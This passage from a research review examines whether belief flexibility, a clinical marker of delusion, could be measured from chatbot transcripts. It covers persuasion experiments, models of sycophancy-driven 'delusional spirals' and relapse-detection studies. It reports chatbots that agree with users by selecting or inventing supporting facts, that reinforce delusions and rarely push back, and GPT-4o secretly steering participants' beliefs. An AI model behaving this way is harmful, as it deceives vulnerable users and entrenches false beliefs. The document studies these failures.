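| 1 | Chatbot told to keep its replies short | 13.8 |
| 1 | Conversation presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| 1 | Participants warned that the chatbot would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
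| 1 | Chatbot told to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |
| 2 | Standard conversation with evidence | 14.6 |
| 2 | One tailored message and no conversation | 11.8 |
| 2 | Conversation about something else, such as cats and dogs | 1.4 |

Removing evidence and reasoning was the only change that clearly weakened the effect. Without them, the chatbot used stories and emotional appeals, and made 0.7 specific factual claims per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions. The first experiment could detect only large differences between versions, so warmth or length may still have a small effect.

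Belief fell even among the most certain fifth of participants. In the second experiment, 23 percent of those who began above the midpoint of the scale ended below it after the standard conversation, compared with 1.5 percent after an unrelated chat. Evidently, people can hold an unusual belief with great confidence and still be flexible about it. A monitor that treated the belief's content or the person's certainty as a sign of inflexibility would misjudge many of these people.

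After the standard conversation in the second experiment, the average rating was still 65.9, on the "true" side of the scale. Of the 1,058 people in the first experiment who received evidence and explained their reaction, 474 (45 percent) had not lowered their rating. These results don't show that people with delusions would respond in the same way. The participants volunteered for online studies, and Costello and colleagues accept that these volunteers may not represent the most committed believers.

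The procedure is as interesting for measurement as the result, because it produced a personal belief statement and two ratings of it without an interviewer. About 95 percent of participants in the first experiment accepted the model's summary of their view. Asking for the first rating before people set out their evidence instead of after, or leaving that evidence out of the statement, made no detectable difference to the fall in ratings. But these measurements were elicited from participants who had agreed to rate their beliefs, and the chatbot supplied the challenge. A company that passively scored ordinary chats would often have neither ratings nor a challenge to the belief.

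The size of the fall is also an imperfect measure of flexibility. It was larger in people who trusted AI more, by about 2 points for each step on a seven-point scale, so a user whose belief barely changes may simply distrust the chatbot. People who scored higher on a questionnaire about open-minded thinking also changed their beliefs more, which gives the measure some support. But they filled in the questionnaire about 12 days after the conversation, and some may have described themselves as open-minded because they had recently changed their minds.

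Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, asked 304 people to rate factual claims and opinions before and after reading an AI reply. They distinguished switching sides from changing the strength of a belief. The distinction is useful because someone whose rating falls from 95 to 70 has moved a good deal without switching. In a surprising number of cases, people moved away from the AI's position, often because they had misread which side it was on. This is another source of error, since apparent defiance in a transcript may be a misunderstanding.

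### A rational user and a sycophantic chatbot

Costello and colleagues' chatbot supplied evidence against the belief, whereas a sycophantic chatbot supplies evidence for it. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) analyzes mathematically how this affects an ideal Bayesian, a user who reasons perfectly by updating her beliefs with the rule of probability used above for the beads.

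The user in their example is undecided whether vaccines are safe, and gives each answer a probability of 50 percent. In the model, vaccines are in fact safe. Each round of the conversation then has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion. She picks it at random in proportion to her current belief, so if she is 70 percent sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so in 70 percent of rounds.
2. The chatbot looks up two facts. Each has a 3 in 5 chance of favouring the true answer and a 2 in 5 chance of favouring the false one.
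3. The chatbot reports one fact. An impartial reply picks at random and reports truthfully. A sycophantic reply gives whatever best supports the opinion she has just stated, even if the chatbot has to make it up.
4. The user updates her belief, on the assumption that the reply was impartial.

Each fact multiplies the odds by 1.5, the same as a bead from the 60:40 jars. Twelve more facts for the false answer than for the true one are enough to raise her confidence in the false answer from 50 percent to just over 99 percent. Chandra and colleagues call it a catastrophic spiral if she passes 99 percent within 100 rounds. They simulated 10,000 conversations at each level of sycophancy.

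With an impartial chatbot, catastrophic spirals were very rare. They became significantly more common once 10 percent of replies were sycophantic. When all replies were sycophantic, half of the conversations ended in a spiral, because the user became certain of whichever answer she happened to voice early on. The chatbot supports what she says, which makes her more confident, so she says it more often and the chatbot supports her again. This happens even though the chatbot in the model isn't trying to convince her of anything.

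Banning false statements reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Suppose the chatbot can only choose between its two true facts, and the user has just said that vaccines are dangerous. If vaccines are safe, the chance that at least one of the facts supports her is 1 − (3/5)², or 64 percent. She believes that the chatbot picks at random, in which case it would give her such a fact only 40 percent of the time if vaccines were safe. Because she hears these facts more often than that, she concludes that vaccines may not be safe, and her reasoning is correct given what she assumed about the chatbot.

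Rising conviction in a chat is therefore not in itself a sign of impaired reasoning, because it may only reflect one-sided evidence. The model also implies that flexibility can't be reliably measured by how many percentage points a user's confidence drops after a contrary fact. At the start, one contrary fact would lower the user's confidence in the false answer from 50 to 40 percent. Once twelve supporting facts have raised her confidence to 99.2 percent, the same contrary fact lowers it only to 98.9 percent. She seems hardly to react, even though she gives the new evidence exactly as much weight as she would have at the start.

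### Objections to the model

The user in the basic model updates her beliefs correctly given her assumptions, but those assumptions can be wrong. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) states that sycophancy misleads a rational person if she takes the chatbot's examples for a fair sample when they are not. It seems fair to reply that a flexible thinker would eventually wonder why the chatbot always agrees with her. Failing to ask would then be part of the inflexibility, and the model would have assumed it from the start.

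Chandra and colleagues partly answer this by modelling a second user, who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic and estimates how much as she goes along. She spirals far less often. Her risk stays significantly above that of a user with an impartial chatbot when between 10 and 50 percent of replies are sycophantic, but it declines from 60 percent upwards because constant agreement makes the sycophancy easier to detect. She finds it harder to detect a chatbot that selects among true facts than one that makes facts up. So the claim that even ideal reasoners spiral is true mainly of those who don't suspect the chatbot.

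Batista and Griffiths' model also implies that the average belief across many users doesn't move, because their chatbot draws its examples as though the user's stated hypothesis were true. If people start out 70 percent sure of one jar in the 60:40 beads task, one bead from such a chatbot raises 54 percent of them to about 78 percent and lowers the other 46 percent to about 61 percent, which averages out at 70. Individuals still become more certain over time, some of them of a falsehood. A company that looked only at average conviction across its users could miss this.

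A more serious objection is that the model starts the user at even odds, which suits someone who is undecided, but few people begin undecided about whether they have woken a chatbot to consciousness. If the man with the van began 99 percent sure that it was harmless, in the model he would say so in 99 rounds out of 100, and a sycophantic chatbot would make him surer still. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that a higher initial belief in the truth makes spirals rarer. The model can therefore explain how a suspicion grows but not where it comes from, and in some people the source may be the beginning of an illness. One-sided evidence and impaired reasoning could easily occur together.

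Batista and Griffiths also found some support for the idea in an experiment with 557 people. They told participants that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a rule and asked them to work it out over three rounds with a chatbot based on GPT-5.1. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but people tend to guess something narrower, such as "increases by two". With the chatbot's ordinary behaviour, only 5.9 percent found the rule, and average confidence rose by 5 points. When the chatbot showed sequences of even numbers picked without regard to the participant's guess, 29.5 percent found it, and confidence fell by 57 points. Participants were randomly assigned to a version, so differences in reasoning ability are unlikely to explain so large a gap, although more people dropped out of the version with random sequences. However, solving a number puzzle is very different from holding a belief about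 being watched.

Neither model has been fitted to a real person's chats, though Mehta and colleagues found signs of influence in both directions in donated logs. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026) presents a later mathematical model that also includes the user's liking for flattery. In this model, a user's opinion can switch between two stable states, one of them delusional. If real beliefs behave like this, there might not be a steady decline in flexibility before the switch, and a monitor that relied on detecting one would be too late.

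The two explanations predict different responses to good opposing evidence. A user whose conviction grew on one-sided evidence should become less convinced, while one who has lost belief flexibility should explain the opposing evidence away or ignore it. A single contrary fact is a poor test, since the rational user at 99.2 percent would need twelve of them to return to 50 percent. Costello and colleagues' conversations came closer to an adequate test because the chatbot made about 26 claims in each, but a sycophantic chatbot seldom gives its user even one such challenge.

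## Turning clinical questions into transcript measures

A clinician can ask every patient the same question, but a program that reads ordinary chats has only what the user happened to write. Its designers have to choose something in the text to stand for the answer to each clinical question, and every choice leaves out some of what the answer would have shown.

### Stand-ins for the clinical items

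The table proposes a stand-in for each item, using the man with the van.

| Clinical item | What could stand for it in a transcript | What goes missing |
|---|---|---|
| Conviction | Words of certainty ("I know", "obviously"), and things he does because of the belief, such as buying a camera | His own rating from 0 to 100. Some people write bluntly about everything, and a man who is completely sure may see no need to mention it |
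| Preoccupation | How many of his messages concern the van, on how many days and at what hours | The time he spends thinking about it away from the chatbot. A chatbot that ends each reply with a question about the van also inflates the count |
| Possibility of being mistaken | Doubt that he volunteers, such as "Could this be a coincidence?" | An answer from people who never raise the matter. Their silence may mean certainty or lack of interest |
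| Reaction to contradiction | What he writes after meeting evidence against the belief | Control over the evidence. The interviewer's hypothetical would be decisive if it were true, while a chatbot's objection may be feeble |
| Alternative explanations | Other explanations that he offers, or asks for and takes seriously | Whether he could have thought of one himself, once the chatbot has listed five |

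Conviction, seemingly the easiest of these to read from text, is harder than it looks. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) asked 1,035 people to rate a belief (for example, that companies generally act in users' best interests) from 0 to 100. The participants then chatted with GPT-4o, which was secretly trying to steer them in most versions of the experiment, and rated the belief again. Four language models read each transcript and the first rating, then predicted the second.

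The predicted changes correlated with the real ones at 0.38 to 0.46, so the transcripts did contain some information. But the best model missed by 14.3 points on average. People's ratings had moved by an average of about 16 points in either direction, so guessing "no change" every time would have missed by about 16. One of the four models did slightly worse than this baseline. Newer models may do better, and people may express a delusion more plainly than an opinion about companies. Even so, the result is discouraging for a monitor, which would usually lack even the first rating.

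As of December 2026, no published instrument appears to score the Maudsley items from chatbot transcripts. The closest is the codebook in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, but none of its 28 codes for individual messages measures how convinced or flexible the user is. One code covers explaining away counterevidence, but it applies only to the chatbot's messages. Outside chatbot research, the review *Examining clinical relevance of interpretation inflexibility in social contexts* reports a similar gap, with many measures of biased interpretation but few that follow how a person revises an interpretation over time.

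### The shortage of challenges

In the study by Zhu and colleagues, reaction to contradiction was the most informative of the Maudsley questions. It is also the hardest to find in a chat, because it appears only after a challenge (evidence or argument against the belief), and chatbots differ widely in how often they offer one.

In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) ran 56 conversations between ChatGPT and a language model playing a user with conspiratorial, delusional or pseudoscientific ideas. Research assistants graded each of ChatGPT's 20 replies per conversation for several behaviours, including pushback, defined as objecting to something problematic or incorrect that the user had said. ChatGPT-5 reinforced delusions less than the older GPT-4o, but it still rarely pushed back.

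How much disagreement a user meets also depends on the product. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the programming interface as on the ChatGPT website. When Kirgis and colleagues tested the same programming interface two months apart, the results reversed completely. Later models also differ from one another. When Moore and colleagues replayed their real conversations, the share of replies that endorsed delusions, claimed sentience or did something similar was 15.6 percent for GPT-5.4 and about 70 percent for one version of Grok 4.20. A reply can fail to endorse a delusion without challenging it, but a Grok user would presumably meet far fewer challenges. A user's apparent flexibility could therefore change because the company had updated its model, even if the user hadn't changed.

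Users also have some control over how much opposing evidence enters the conversation. One participant in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals* asked the chatbot to disregard reality. Another, who had come to believe that the chatbot was being tormented, brought it articles and accounts from friends that suggested otherwise, and the chatbot dismissed them. A user who brings in such material is at least looking at opposing evidence, and a program that counted only the chatbot's objections would miss this.

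A challenge to a user's belief can even be missing from the record. A ChatGPT user can edit an earlier message and resend it, which starts a new branch of the conversation. The researchers who analysed the donated logs had to keep one branch and drop the rest. If the man with the van disliked the suggestion that a plumber had parked there, he could reword his question until he got a more agreeable reply. That would be among the least flexible things a person can do in a chat, but the surviving branch would show no sign of it.

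### An illustrative score

The simplest way to score reactions to challenges is as a proportion:

**F = challenges met with doubt, revision or an alternative ÷ all challenges**

The following examples illustrate how statements could be coded and are not a validated instrument. "Maybe you're right" would count as doubt, "It probably isn't the police, then" as revision, and "I suppose next door could be having work done" as an alternative. "So they're paying the plumber" would not count as any of these, as in the Maudsley interview.

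In his first week, the man meets ten challenges and responds flexibly to six, so F is 60 percent. In the fourth week he meets nine and responds flexibly to one, so F is 11 percent. The drop is large, but each percentage is based on only a few challenges. The 95 percent interval, roughly the range of underlying rates compatible with the count, is about 31 to 83 percent for the first week and about 2 to 44 percent for the fourth. The intervals overlap, so the decline is not established.

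Whether the intervals overlap is only a rough guide, so it is better to compare the counts directly. Fisher's exact test, which is designed for small counts, gives a two-sided p-value of 0.057, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. If the man had not changed and his seven flexible replies had fallen at random among the 19 challenges, at least six of them would land in the first week about 4 times in 100. That might be reason enough for his sister to telephone him, but a company that scored millions of users this way would flag a great many people who had not changed.

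Detecting smaller declines takes far more data. A monitor would need roughly 97 challenges in each of the two weeks to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 60 to 40 percent. If the chatbot objected to one message in twenty, the man would have to send it more than 1,900 messages about the van every week.

These calculations also make the score look better than it is, because they treat all challenges as independent and equally strong. Ten objections in one evening's argument are closer to one challenge than to ten. A person can also dismiss "it might be a coincidence" more easily, and more reasonably, than a photograph of the plumber's invoice. Raters could grade the strength of each challenge, as Kirgis and colleagues graded each instance of pushback from 1 to 3, but this would add another source of disagreement between raters.

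Some replies fit neither category. *AI Psychosis* (2026), which scores messages for delusion-related language, includes a paraphrased conversation with a user who keeps imagining a café that seems to exist somewhere already. The chatbot suggests that repetition can make an idea feel more certain than it is. The user answers, "I even gave the café a name at one point." The user could be avoiding the chatbot's point, arguing further that the café exists, or starting to admit having made it up. Counting the reply as inflexible lowers F, while leaving it out shrinks a denominator that is already too small.

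If the chatbot never challenges a user, F is undefined. Recording it as zero would make the user look rigid because of the chatbot's behavior. Users without a score would include those whose chatbot agrees with everything they write, who may well be most at risk.

### Messages that don't express the user's own view

So far we have assumed that the man wrote every message himself and meant what he wrote. These four invented messages all come from his account on one evening.

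| Message | What a scorer might record | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| "Save your breath, Inspector. Nothing you say will change my mind about that van." | Refuses to consider being mistaken | He and the chatbot are playing a detective game |
| "Marek laughed at the plumber's bill. They had forged it, of course." | Rejects evidence against the belief | He is writing a thriller |
| "I accept that I may have been mistaken about the vehicle." | Admits a possible mistake | He has pasted in a letter that a neighbour wants him to sign |
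| "It's obviously just the plumber's van, isn't it?" | Offers an alternative explanation | His daughter has borrowed the tablet |

The game and the thriller would make him look more rigid than he is, while the letter and his daughter's question would make him look more flexible. Because the errors go in both directions, raising or lowering a threshold would not correct them.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals* has codebook rules for most of these cases. They exclude jokes, hypothetical statements, fiction, and documents the user included that address someone else. The researchers still needed many rounds of revision before their language model could separate role play from sincere statements reasonably well, and they warn that errors remain. The codebook has no rule for a second person using the account, and the text alone often would not reveal that this had happened.

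Discarding everything that looks like fiction is also risky. One participant started by writing stories with a chatbot and came to believe the chatbot was a sentient version of one of the characters. A program that skipped the stories might have missed the period when the belief formed. The program should measure whether the person believes the idea, regardless of how much they write about it. Anthropic's rubric for rating conversations also separates engagement with an idea from conviction.

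### Asking the user

The measures so far are passive, meaning they score whatever the user writes. In elicited measurement, the chatbot would ask a question designed to reveal belief flexibility.

The best evidence on how much it matters whether someone asks about symptoms comes from clinical interviews about psychotic symptoms in general. In *Using Large Language Models to Measure Symptom Severity in Patients At Risk*, Chen, Horga and Escola (2025) had a language model read interviews with people at high risk of schizophrenia and estimate the severity of 24 symptoms, each from 1 to 7. In some interviews, which were semi-structured, the interviewer asked about symptoms systematically. Others were open conversations. The figures below are for the interviews in English.

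| | Semi-structured | Open |
|---|---|---|
| Number of transcripts | 374 | 238 |
| Model's average total (clinicians' average was about 38) | 36 | 28 |
| Correlation with clinicians' totals | 0.58 | 0.39 |
| Intraclass correlation (1 is perfect agreement) | 0.73 | 0.42 |

The model underrated suspiciousness and hallucinations, among other symptoms, in the open conversations, apparently because people did not mention them unless asked. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of asking, because the open interviews also varied more in length and content. Even the open interviews involved a clinician, which gave them more structure than an ordinary chat about a van, or about a spreadsheet with a remark about a van in the middle.

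A chatbot could ask the clinical question about alternative explanations in one sentence. It would ask the man the same question in the first week and the fourth, whether or not it had objected to anything in between.

Asking the question may change the belief, since it closely resembles the exercises in reasoning therapies. Loosening the belief would help the user, but later answers would no longer show what would have happened without the question. Asking alone may have little effect, since repeated questioning before the training made no significant difference in the small pilot study by Waller and colleagues. But those patients were all at least 75 percent convinced of their delusion. People whose beliefs are still forming might be easier to sway, and a monitor might question them every week.

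Asking users how sure they are of a belief could also alarm them. A user who suspects he is under surveillance might take the question as confirmation, start hiding his views or switch to another chatbot. Someone without such fears may still feel examined and give whatever answer ends the questioning soonest.

Clinicians soften this by first going through the person's evidence sensitively, as Garety and colleagues describe. A chatbot could do the same, but a sycophantic chatbot also discusses the evidence for a delusion at length and with sympathy. The hypothetical contradiction carries a further risk. "Suppose your neighbour showed you a bill" is plainly a supposition in an interview room, but a chatbot user might later remember the bill as something the chatbot had found out.

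Users could agree in advance to answer an occasional question, as participants in the conspiracy-theory experiments agreed to rate their beliefs. This would remove the surprise and much of the ethical difficulty. But the users who agreed would tend to be those who trust the company, so a monitor for growing suspicion would miss many of the people it was built to find.

### How researchers could validate a score

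Validation would start by checking that two people scoring the same transcript agree on which points are challenges and which replies are flexible. Trained raters mostly agree when they score the Maudsley interview, but chats have proved harder. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the two human graders' scores for individual behaviours, including pushback, correlated at only 0.41. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals*, kappa among three raters was −0.07, slightly worse than chance, for the code about explaining away counterevidence. They rated 20 messages, and a majority did not find the behaviour in any of them. Kappa is unreliable when cases are so rare, but the result doesn't show that raters can agree on this code.

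Labels from language models differ in a similar way. *Automated Detection and Classification of Delusion-related Content in Naturalistic Audio Diaries* (2026) compares the labels that three models gave to diary transcripts. Kappa between pairs of models was 0.67 to 0.72 for whether a transcript contained a delusion, but only 0.24 to 0.42 for how the person behaved in response. Flexibility also concerns how someone responds, so it may be equally hard to label.

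Labelling errors tend to make a decline look smaller. If a scorer correctly labels 80 percent of both flexible and inflexible replies, a true fall in F from 60 to 11 percent appears as a fall from 56 to 27 percent. The scorer also has to stay the same. Chen and colleagues noticed in early tests that seemingly harmless changes to the wording of the model's instructions could strongly affect its scores. A company that updated its scoring model or reworded the instructions halfway through the month might measure a false decline or miss a real one.

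Once raters agree, researchers can compare the score with a clinical interview. Chatbot users would take the Maudsley interview about the same belief in the same week as the chats, because answers can shift over a few months even without training. The interviewer would not have seen the chats. The sample would need to include people with depression and healthy people with a grievance, many of whom also react inflexibly to contradiction. Researchers would check whether F correlates more strongly with the interviewer's flexibility ratings than with conviction, verbal ability or a blunt style.

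A measure needs this comparison even when its label sounds plausible. Shen and colleagues applied prompts from earlier research on detecting manipulation to their own conversations, then compared the scores with how much people's beliefs had changed. Only one of the nine scores, a general rating of persuasiveness, correlated significantly with the change, and the correlation was weak (0.14). The prompts may well identify manipulative language, as their designers intended, but detecting such language is little help in telling whether anyone's mind changed.

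The choice of statistic can also mislead. In the study by Chen and colleagues, the open interviews did slightly better than the semi-structured ones on one measure, the share of symptom ratings within one point of the clinician's (a median of 88 percent against 84). This is probably because many symptoms were absent or mild, so a model that gives low ratings is usually close. A flexibility monitor could seem accurate in the same way by calling nearly everyone flexible.

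A monitor for decline has to predict later interviews, which is harder than matching a single one. Researchers would score several weeks of chats, interview the users again a month or two later, and check whether a fall in F predicted a loss of flexibility. They would also have to show that the monitor is more accurate than a forecast of no change. Chen and colleagues made this comparison for 153 patients with at least two visits. Assuming that each patient's total was the same as last time gave a typical error of 7.2 points. The model's error was 6.3 when it was given the new transcript, the earlier transcript and the clinician's earlier score. Without the earlier score, it did worse than the no-change forecast, even with the earlier transcript.

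This is a problem for chatbot companies, which have many old transcripts but almost never a clinician's score to go with them. Chen and colleagues also had too few repeated visits to examine the central question of whether the model could detect change within one person.

Finally, the score has to work equally well for different groups of users. On semi-structured interviews, the model did about as well in other languages (an intraclass correlation of 0.70) as in English. On open interviews, which are closer to ordinary chat, it underestimated the total by 10.4 points in English, 6.9 in Korean and 4.8 in Spanish. If those differences reflect language, a monitor with a single cut-off would flag a Spanish speaker sooner than an equally ill English speaker. They may not, since the samples were small and the model had less to underestimate in any group with milder symptoms. There is no similar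 evidence for chat logs, because *Characterizing Delusional Spirals* left out logs in languages other than English.

The kind of delusion may matter too. Ward and Garety cite a study in which inflexibility was more strongly associated with grandiose delusions than with persecutory ones. The theories in the logs that Mehta and colleagues analysed were often grandiose. A cut-off set using clinic patients with persecutory delusions might therefore be wrong for a user who believes he has discovered how to travel faster than light.

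## Diaries and social media posts of people with psychosis

No one appears to have developed a belief flexibility score for chats yet. Researchers have tried the related tasks of finding delusional content in what people with psychosis say in daily life and predicting relapse from their posts, searches or phone use.

### Delusional content in audio diaries

*Automated Detection and Classification of Delusion-related Content in Naturalistic Audio Diaries*, a 2026 study led from the University of Washington, is the fullest test of the content task. It used audio diaries that 231 people in 43 US states recorded on their phones over 30 days. All of them had at least moderate persecutory ideation, meaning thoughts that others intend to harm them. The researchers took each person's first diary of more than 30 seconds and dropped the very short ones, which left 136 transcripts. They used 14 to refine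 their instructions and 122 for the test.

Two licensed clinical psychologists labelled the transcripts after training on a written guideline. They agreed in only 61.8 percent of cases on whether a diary contained a delusion. The study's percentages imply that both said yes to 60 diaries, both said no to 24, and they disagreed about 52. These counts give a kappa of roughly 0.18 to 0.29, depending on whether one psychologist said yes much more often than the other. Raters of the Maudsley items agreed much more closely, but a Maudsley interviewer can ask what the person meant, which a reader of a diary can't do.

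When both psychologists saw a delusion, they agreed on its type 91.7 percent of the time, but high agreement was to be expected because nearly all the delusions were persecutory. They agreed on the intensity of the speaker's emotion in just 29 percent of cases, and the researchers left intensity out of the main analysis.

A third expert settled the disagreements, so the answer treated as correct for 52 of the 136 diaries is one person's judgment. The language models' most detailed instructions came from the guideline this expert applied. A model's agreement with the expert may therefore reflect an accurate interpretation of the speaker, or only the use of the same rules. Newer models could agree with the expert more often without resolving this uncertainty.

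The study reports its results as F1, which combines precision (another name for positive predictive value) and recall (another name for sensitivity):

**F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)**

F1 stays close to the lower of precision and recall. A program with perfect recall and 10 percent precision scores 0.18, although the plain average would be 0.55. F1 does not count the diaries without delusions that the program correctly leaves unflagged, and it depends on how common delusions are in the sample. In this test, 63 of the 122 diaries contained a delusion by the final labels, so a program that flagged every diary would have scored 0.68.

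The researchers used three open-weight models, which they could run on private servers so that no recording left the institution. The counts below follow from the published F1 scores and label totals.

| Model | Diaries with a delusion that it flagged (of 63) | Diaries without one that it flagged (of 59) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS | 62 | 17 | 0.873 |
| GLM-4.6 | 57 | 13 | 0.857 |
| Qwen-3 | 52 | 9 | 0.839 |

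A majority vote of the three models scored 0.872 for detecting the presence of a delusion and 0.779 for identifying its type. That is about as good as the best single model on each task, so the main benefit of voting is that researchers don't have to know in advance which model will do best.

The models received instructions at four levels of detail. The simplest only named the categories, the next added definitions, the third added rules for telling similar categories apart (such as "Is there a threat?"), and the last added short examples. The extra detail made little difference to detecting a delusion, where the vote's score rose from 0.853 to 0.872. It helped more with identifying the type of delusion, because the models assigned fewer wrong categories. For the speaker's emotional response, the vote did worse with the full instructions (0.800) than with category names alone (0.839). Flexibility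 also concerns how a person responds to a belief, so anyone writing rules for it would have to check that the rules help.

The researchers also had GPT-OSS and GLM-4.6 debate the 31 diaries whose delusion type they disagreed on, with Qwen-3 making the final decision. On these diaries, the F1 for detecting whether a delusion was present was 0.667 after debate, compared with 0.77 to 0.83 for the three models working alone. With so few diaries, these estimates are imprecise. In one of the failures, the speaker felt that people were researching them online for things to use against them, but added that it takes them a while to realise how irrational such thoughts are. GPT-OSS initially matched the human label, "Persecutory". GLM-4.6 found no delusion, arguing that doubt and insight don't fit with fixed conviction, and GPT-OSS dropped its label within one turn.

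The study counts this as a correct answer lost, but GLM-4.6's argument was defensible, because the DSM defines delusions as fixed beliefs. The labels classify beliefs by subject and leave out the speaker's doubt, which a measure of flexibility would need to capture. The man's tentative suspicion about the van in his first week and his certainty in the fourth could both be labelled "Persecutory". The closest category to flexibility covers constructive engagement with reality, including reframing an experience. It appears once in the final human labels for 122 diaries, and GLM-4.6 assigned it eight times.

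The study also can't provide a false positive rate for the public, because everyone who recorded a diary had persecutory ideation. The models flagged between 15 and 29 percent of the diaries without a delusion. The rate might be lower for ordinary users, who presumably talk about threats less often, but the size of any difference can't be estimated from these data. The researchers analysed only one diary per person, although participants had recorded for a month, so they did not test whether the models could track changes in a person over time.

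### Predicting relapse from Facebook posts

The closest precedent for detecting deterioration within one person is research on psychotic relapse. In *Detecting relapse in youth with psychotic disorders*, Birnbaum, Ernala and colleagues (2019) analysed 52,815 Facebook posts from 51 young people with a recent-onset psychotic disorder, all of whom had been readmitted to hospital at least once. They treated the month before each readmission as a relapse and every other month as relatively healthy.

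Relapses were rare (49 months, compared with 719 healthy months) and differed from person to person, so the researchers trained their system only on healthy months. It learned what these usually looked like and flagged any month that seemed unusual, based on people's word choice, sentence complexity, and activity such as adding friends or posting at night. The researchers tested it on 72 healthy months they had set aside and all 49 relapse months.

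Birnbaum and colleagues report a specificity of 0.71 and a sensitivity of 0.38, but they defined a healthy month as the "positive" case, which reverses the usual meaning of both terms. The system flagged 71 percent of the months before an admission, but it correctly cleared only 38 percent of the healthy months and falsely flagged the other 62 percent. *Data Infrastructures in Context*, a set of slides by study co-author De Choudhury, gives the counts for a slightly different version, which flagged 39 of the 49 relapse months and 45 of the 72 healthy ones.

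The published version was only slightly more likely to raise an alarm for a month before an admission than for a healthy month, and with so few months the difference could be due to chance. If the same rates held for all 768 months in the study, the system would raise about 35 correct alarms and 449 false ones. About 7 percent of its alarms would be correct, compared with about 6 percent if months were picked at random.

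Some of the false alarms may have been real deteriorations. Medical records were available for 20 of the 45 healthy months that the system had flagged, and the records for 18 of those 20 documented psychotic symptoms that had not led to an admission. This suggests that hospital dates are a crude measure of relapse. However, Birnbaum and colleagues don't report the same check for healthy months that the system had not flagged. People with psychotic disorders often have some symptoms between admissions, so the records for those months might have documented symptoms about as often.

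Before a relapse, people also used more words about anger and death, swore more, and wrote less about work, friends and health. Words expressing certainty became less than half as frequent (an average score of 0.0040, against 0.0091 in healthy months), while tentative words barely changed, so a monitor that counted expressions of certainty would have given misleading results. This doesn't show that people became less sure of their delusions, because the researchers compared many word categories and the posts could be about anything. But it does suggest that general word counts are a poor guide to how firmly someone holds a particular belief.

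### Searches and phone data

Later studies have mostly moved from posts to phones and smartwatches. Ghelfi, Healy and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI to Detect Psychosis Relapse*, searched the literature up to January 2026 and found ten eligible studies, with between 7 and 268 participants each. These came from even fewer independent groups of patients, since four of the studies used one American dataset and three used one Greek dataset. (The review reprints the Facebook study's figures without mentioning the reversed definitions. A reader would conclude that the system missed most relapses and cleared most healthy months, when it did the opposite.)

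Only three of the ten studies relied on social media or searches. In the search study, which included 42 patients and 74 healthy people, the patients' queries became shorter during relapse periods. Its best models had an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.71. AUC is the chance that a system gives a randomly chosen real case a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

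In the American phone data, unusual activity was more common before relapses but predicted them poorly. *Biomarkers for Predicting Clinical Deterioration in Schizophrenia-Spectrum Disorders*, a 2026 review, describes a study of 60 patients in which unusual patterns of phone activity were 108 percent more frequent in the 30 days before a relapse than in stable periods. According to Ghelfi and colleagues, the same study's system detected only 25 percent of relapses, with a specificity of 88 percent. A more sensitive system, tested on largely the same patients, detected 77 percent, but its precision was 0.06, so about 16 of every 17 alarms were false. That was still better than chance, because only 3.7 percent of the data came from periods close to a relapse.

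The highest scores came from the smallest study. Its smartwatch system, developed with seven patients, reached an F1 of 0.98, which fell to 0.78 in a separate group of 30. Ghelfi and colleagues found that this was the only one of the ten studies to test its system on an independent group.

*Digital and Immersive Technologies for Rehabilitation in Complex Psychosis* concludes that monitoring of this kind has not yet been validated as an early-warning system for relapse. The CONNECT study, described in *Views of People With Psychosis About Algorithm-Based Relapse Prediction and Data Sharing*, is developing an algorithm that will combine phone data with patients' regular reports of their symptoms.

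For all these systems, the researchers already knew that the participants had a psychotic disorder and usually knew when they had relapsed, information a chatbot company would lack. The systems also predict relapse, which can involve hallucinations, disorganised thinking or a sleepless week, with or without any change in how someone handles evidence. Even an accurate relapse detector might therefore not measure belief flexibility.

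### Labels that stand in for a diagnosis

Few researchers have access to patients' records, so many train classifiers on a stand-in for a diagnosis, such as membership of a mental health forum. In *Methodological Gaps in Predicting Mental Health States from Social Media*, Ernala, Birnbaum and colleagues (2019) tested how well such classifiers work on people whose diagnosis is known. They trained three classifiers on Twitter users, using a different stand-in for a schizophrenia diagnosis for each, and a fourth on diagnosed patients. They then tested all four on 20 patients and 9 healthy people, none of whom had been in the training data.

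| Who counted as having schizophrenia in training | AUC on the same kind of data | AUC on the 29 people |
|---|---|---|
| Followers of a schizophrenia support organisation's account | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| People who said they had the diagnosis | 0.80 | 0.38 |
| People who said so and whom clinicians judged genuine | 0.85 | 0.51 |
| Diagnosed patients | 0.76 | 0.82 |

The classifier that scored best in development scored worst on real patients. Its AUC was 0.20, far below the 0.50 expected from guessing, so it usually ranked healthy people as more likely to have schizophrenia than the patients. It labelled five of the nine healthy people as ill, but only two of the 20 patients.

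Ernala and colleagues traced the errors to the labels. People who follow a support organisation include clinicians, charity workers and relatives, so the classifier learned the language of people who discuss mental illness in public, with words such as "stigma" and "illness". It wrongly flagged a healthy person who had written "use my phone in day mode because I am mentally ill". Most of the patients had private accounts, and they seldom wrote about their condition. One posted mainly about travel and hobbies. The classifier also treated swearing as a sign of health, although some patients swore a lot and, in the Facebook study, swearing increased before a relapse.

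Twenty-nine people are too few to rank the three stand-ins with confidence. The stand-in classifiers may also have failed partly because they were trained on Twitter data, while 99 percent of the posts from the patients and the healthy comparison group came from Facebook. Ernala and colleagues checked that the language on the two sites was similar on average, but that offers little reassurance given a later study by several of the same researchers.

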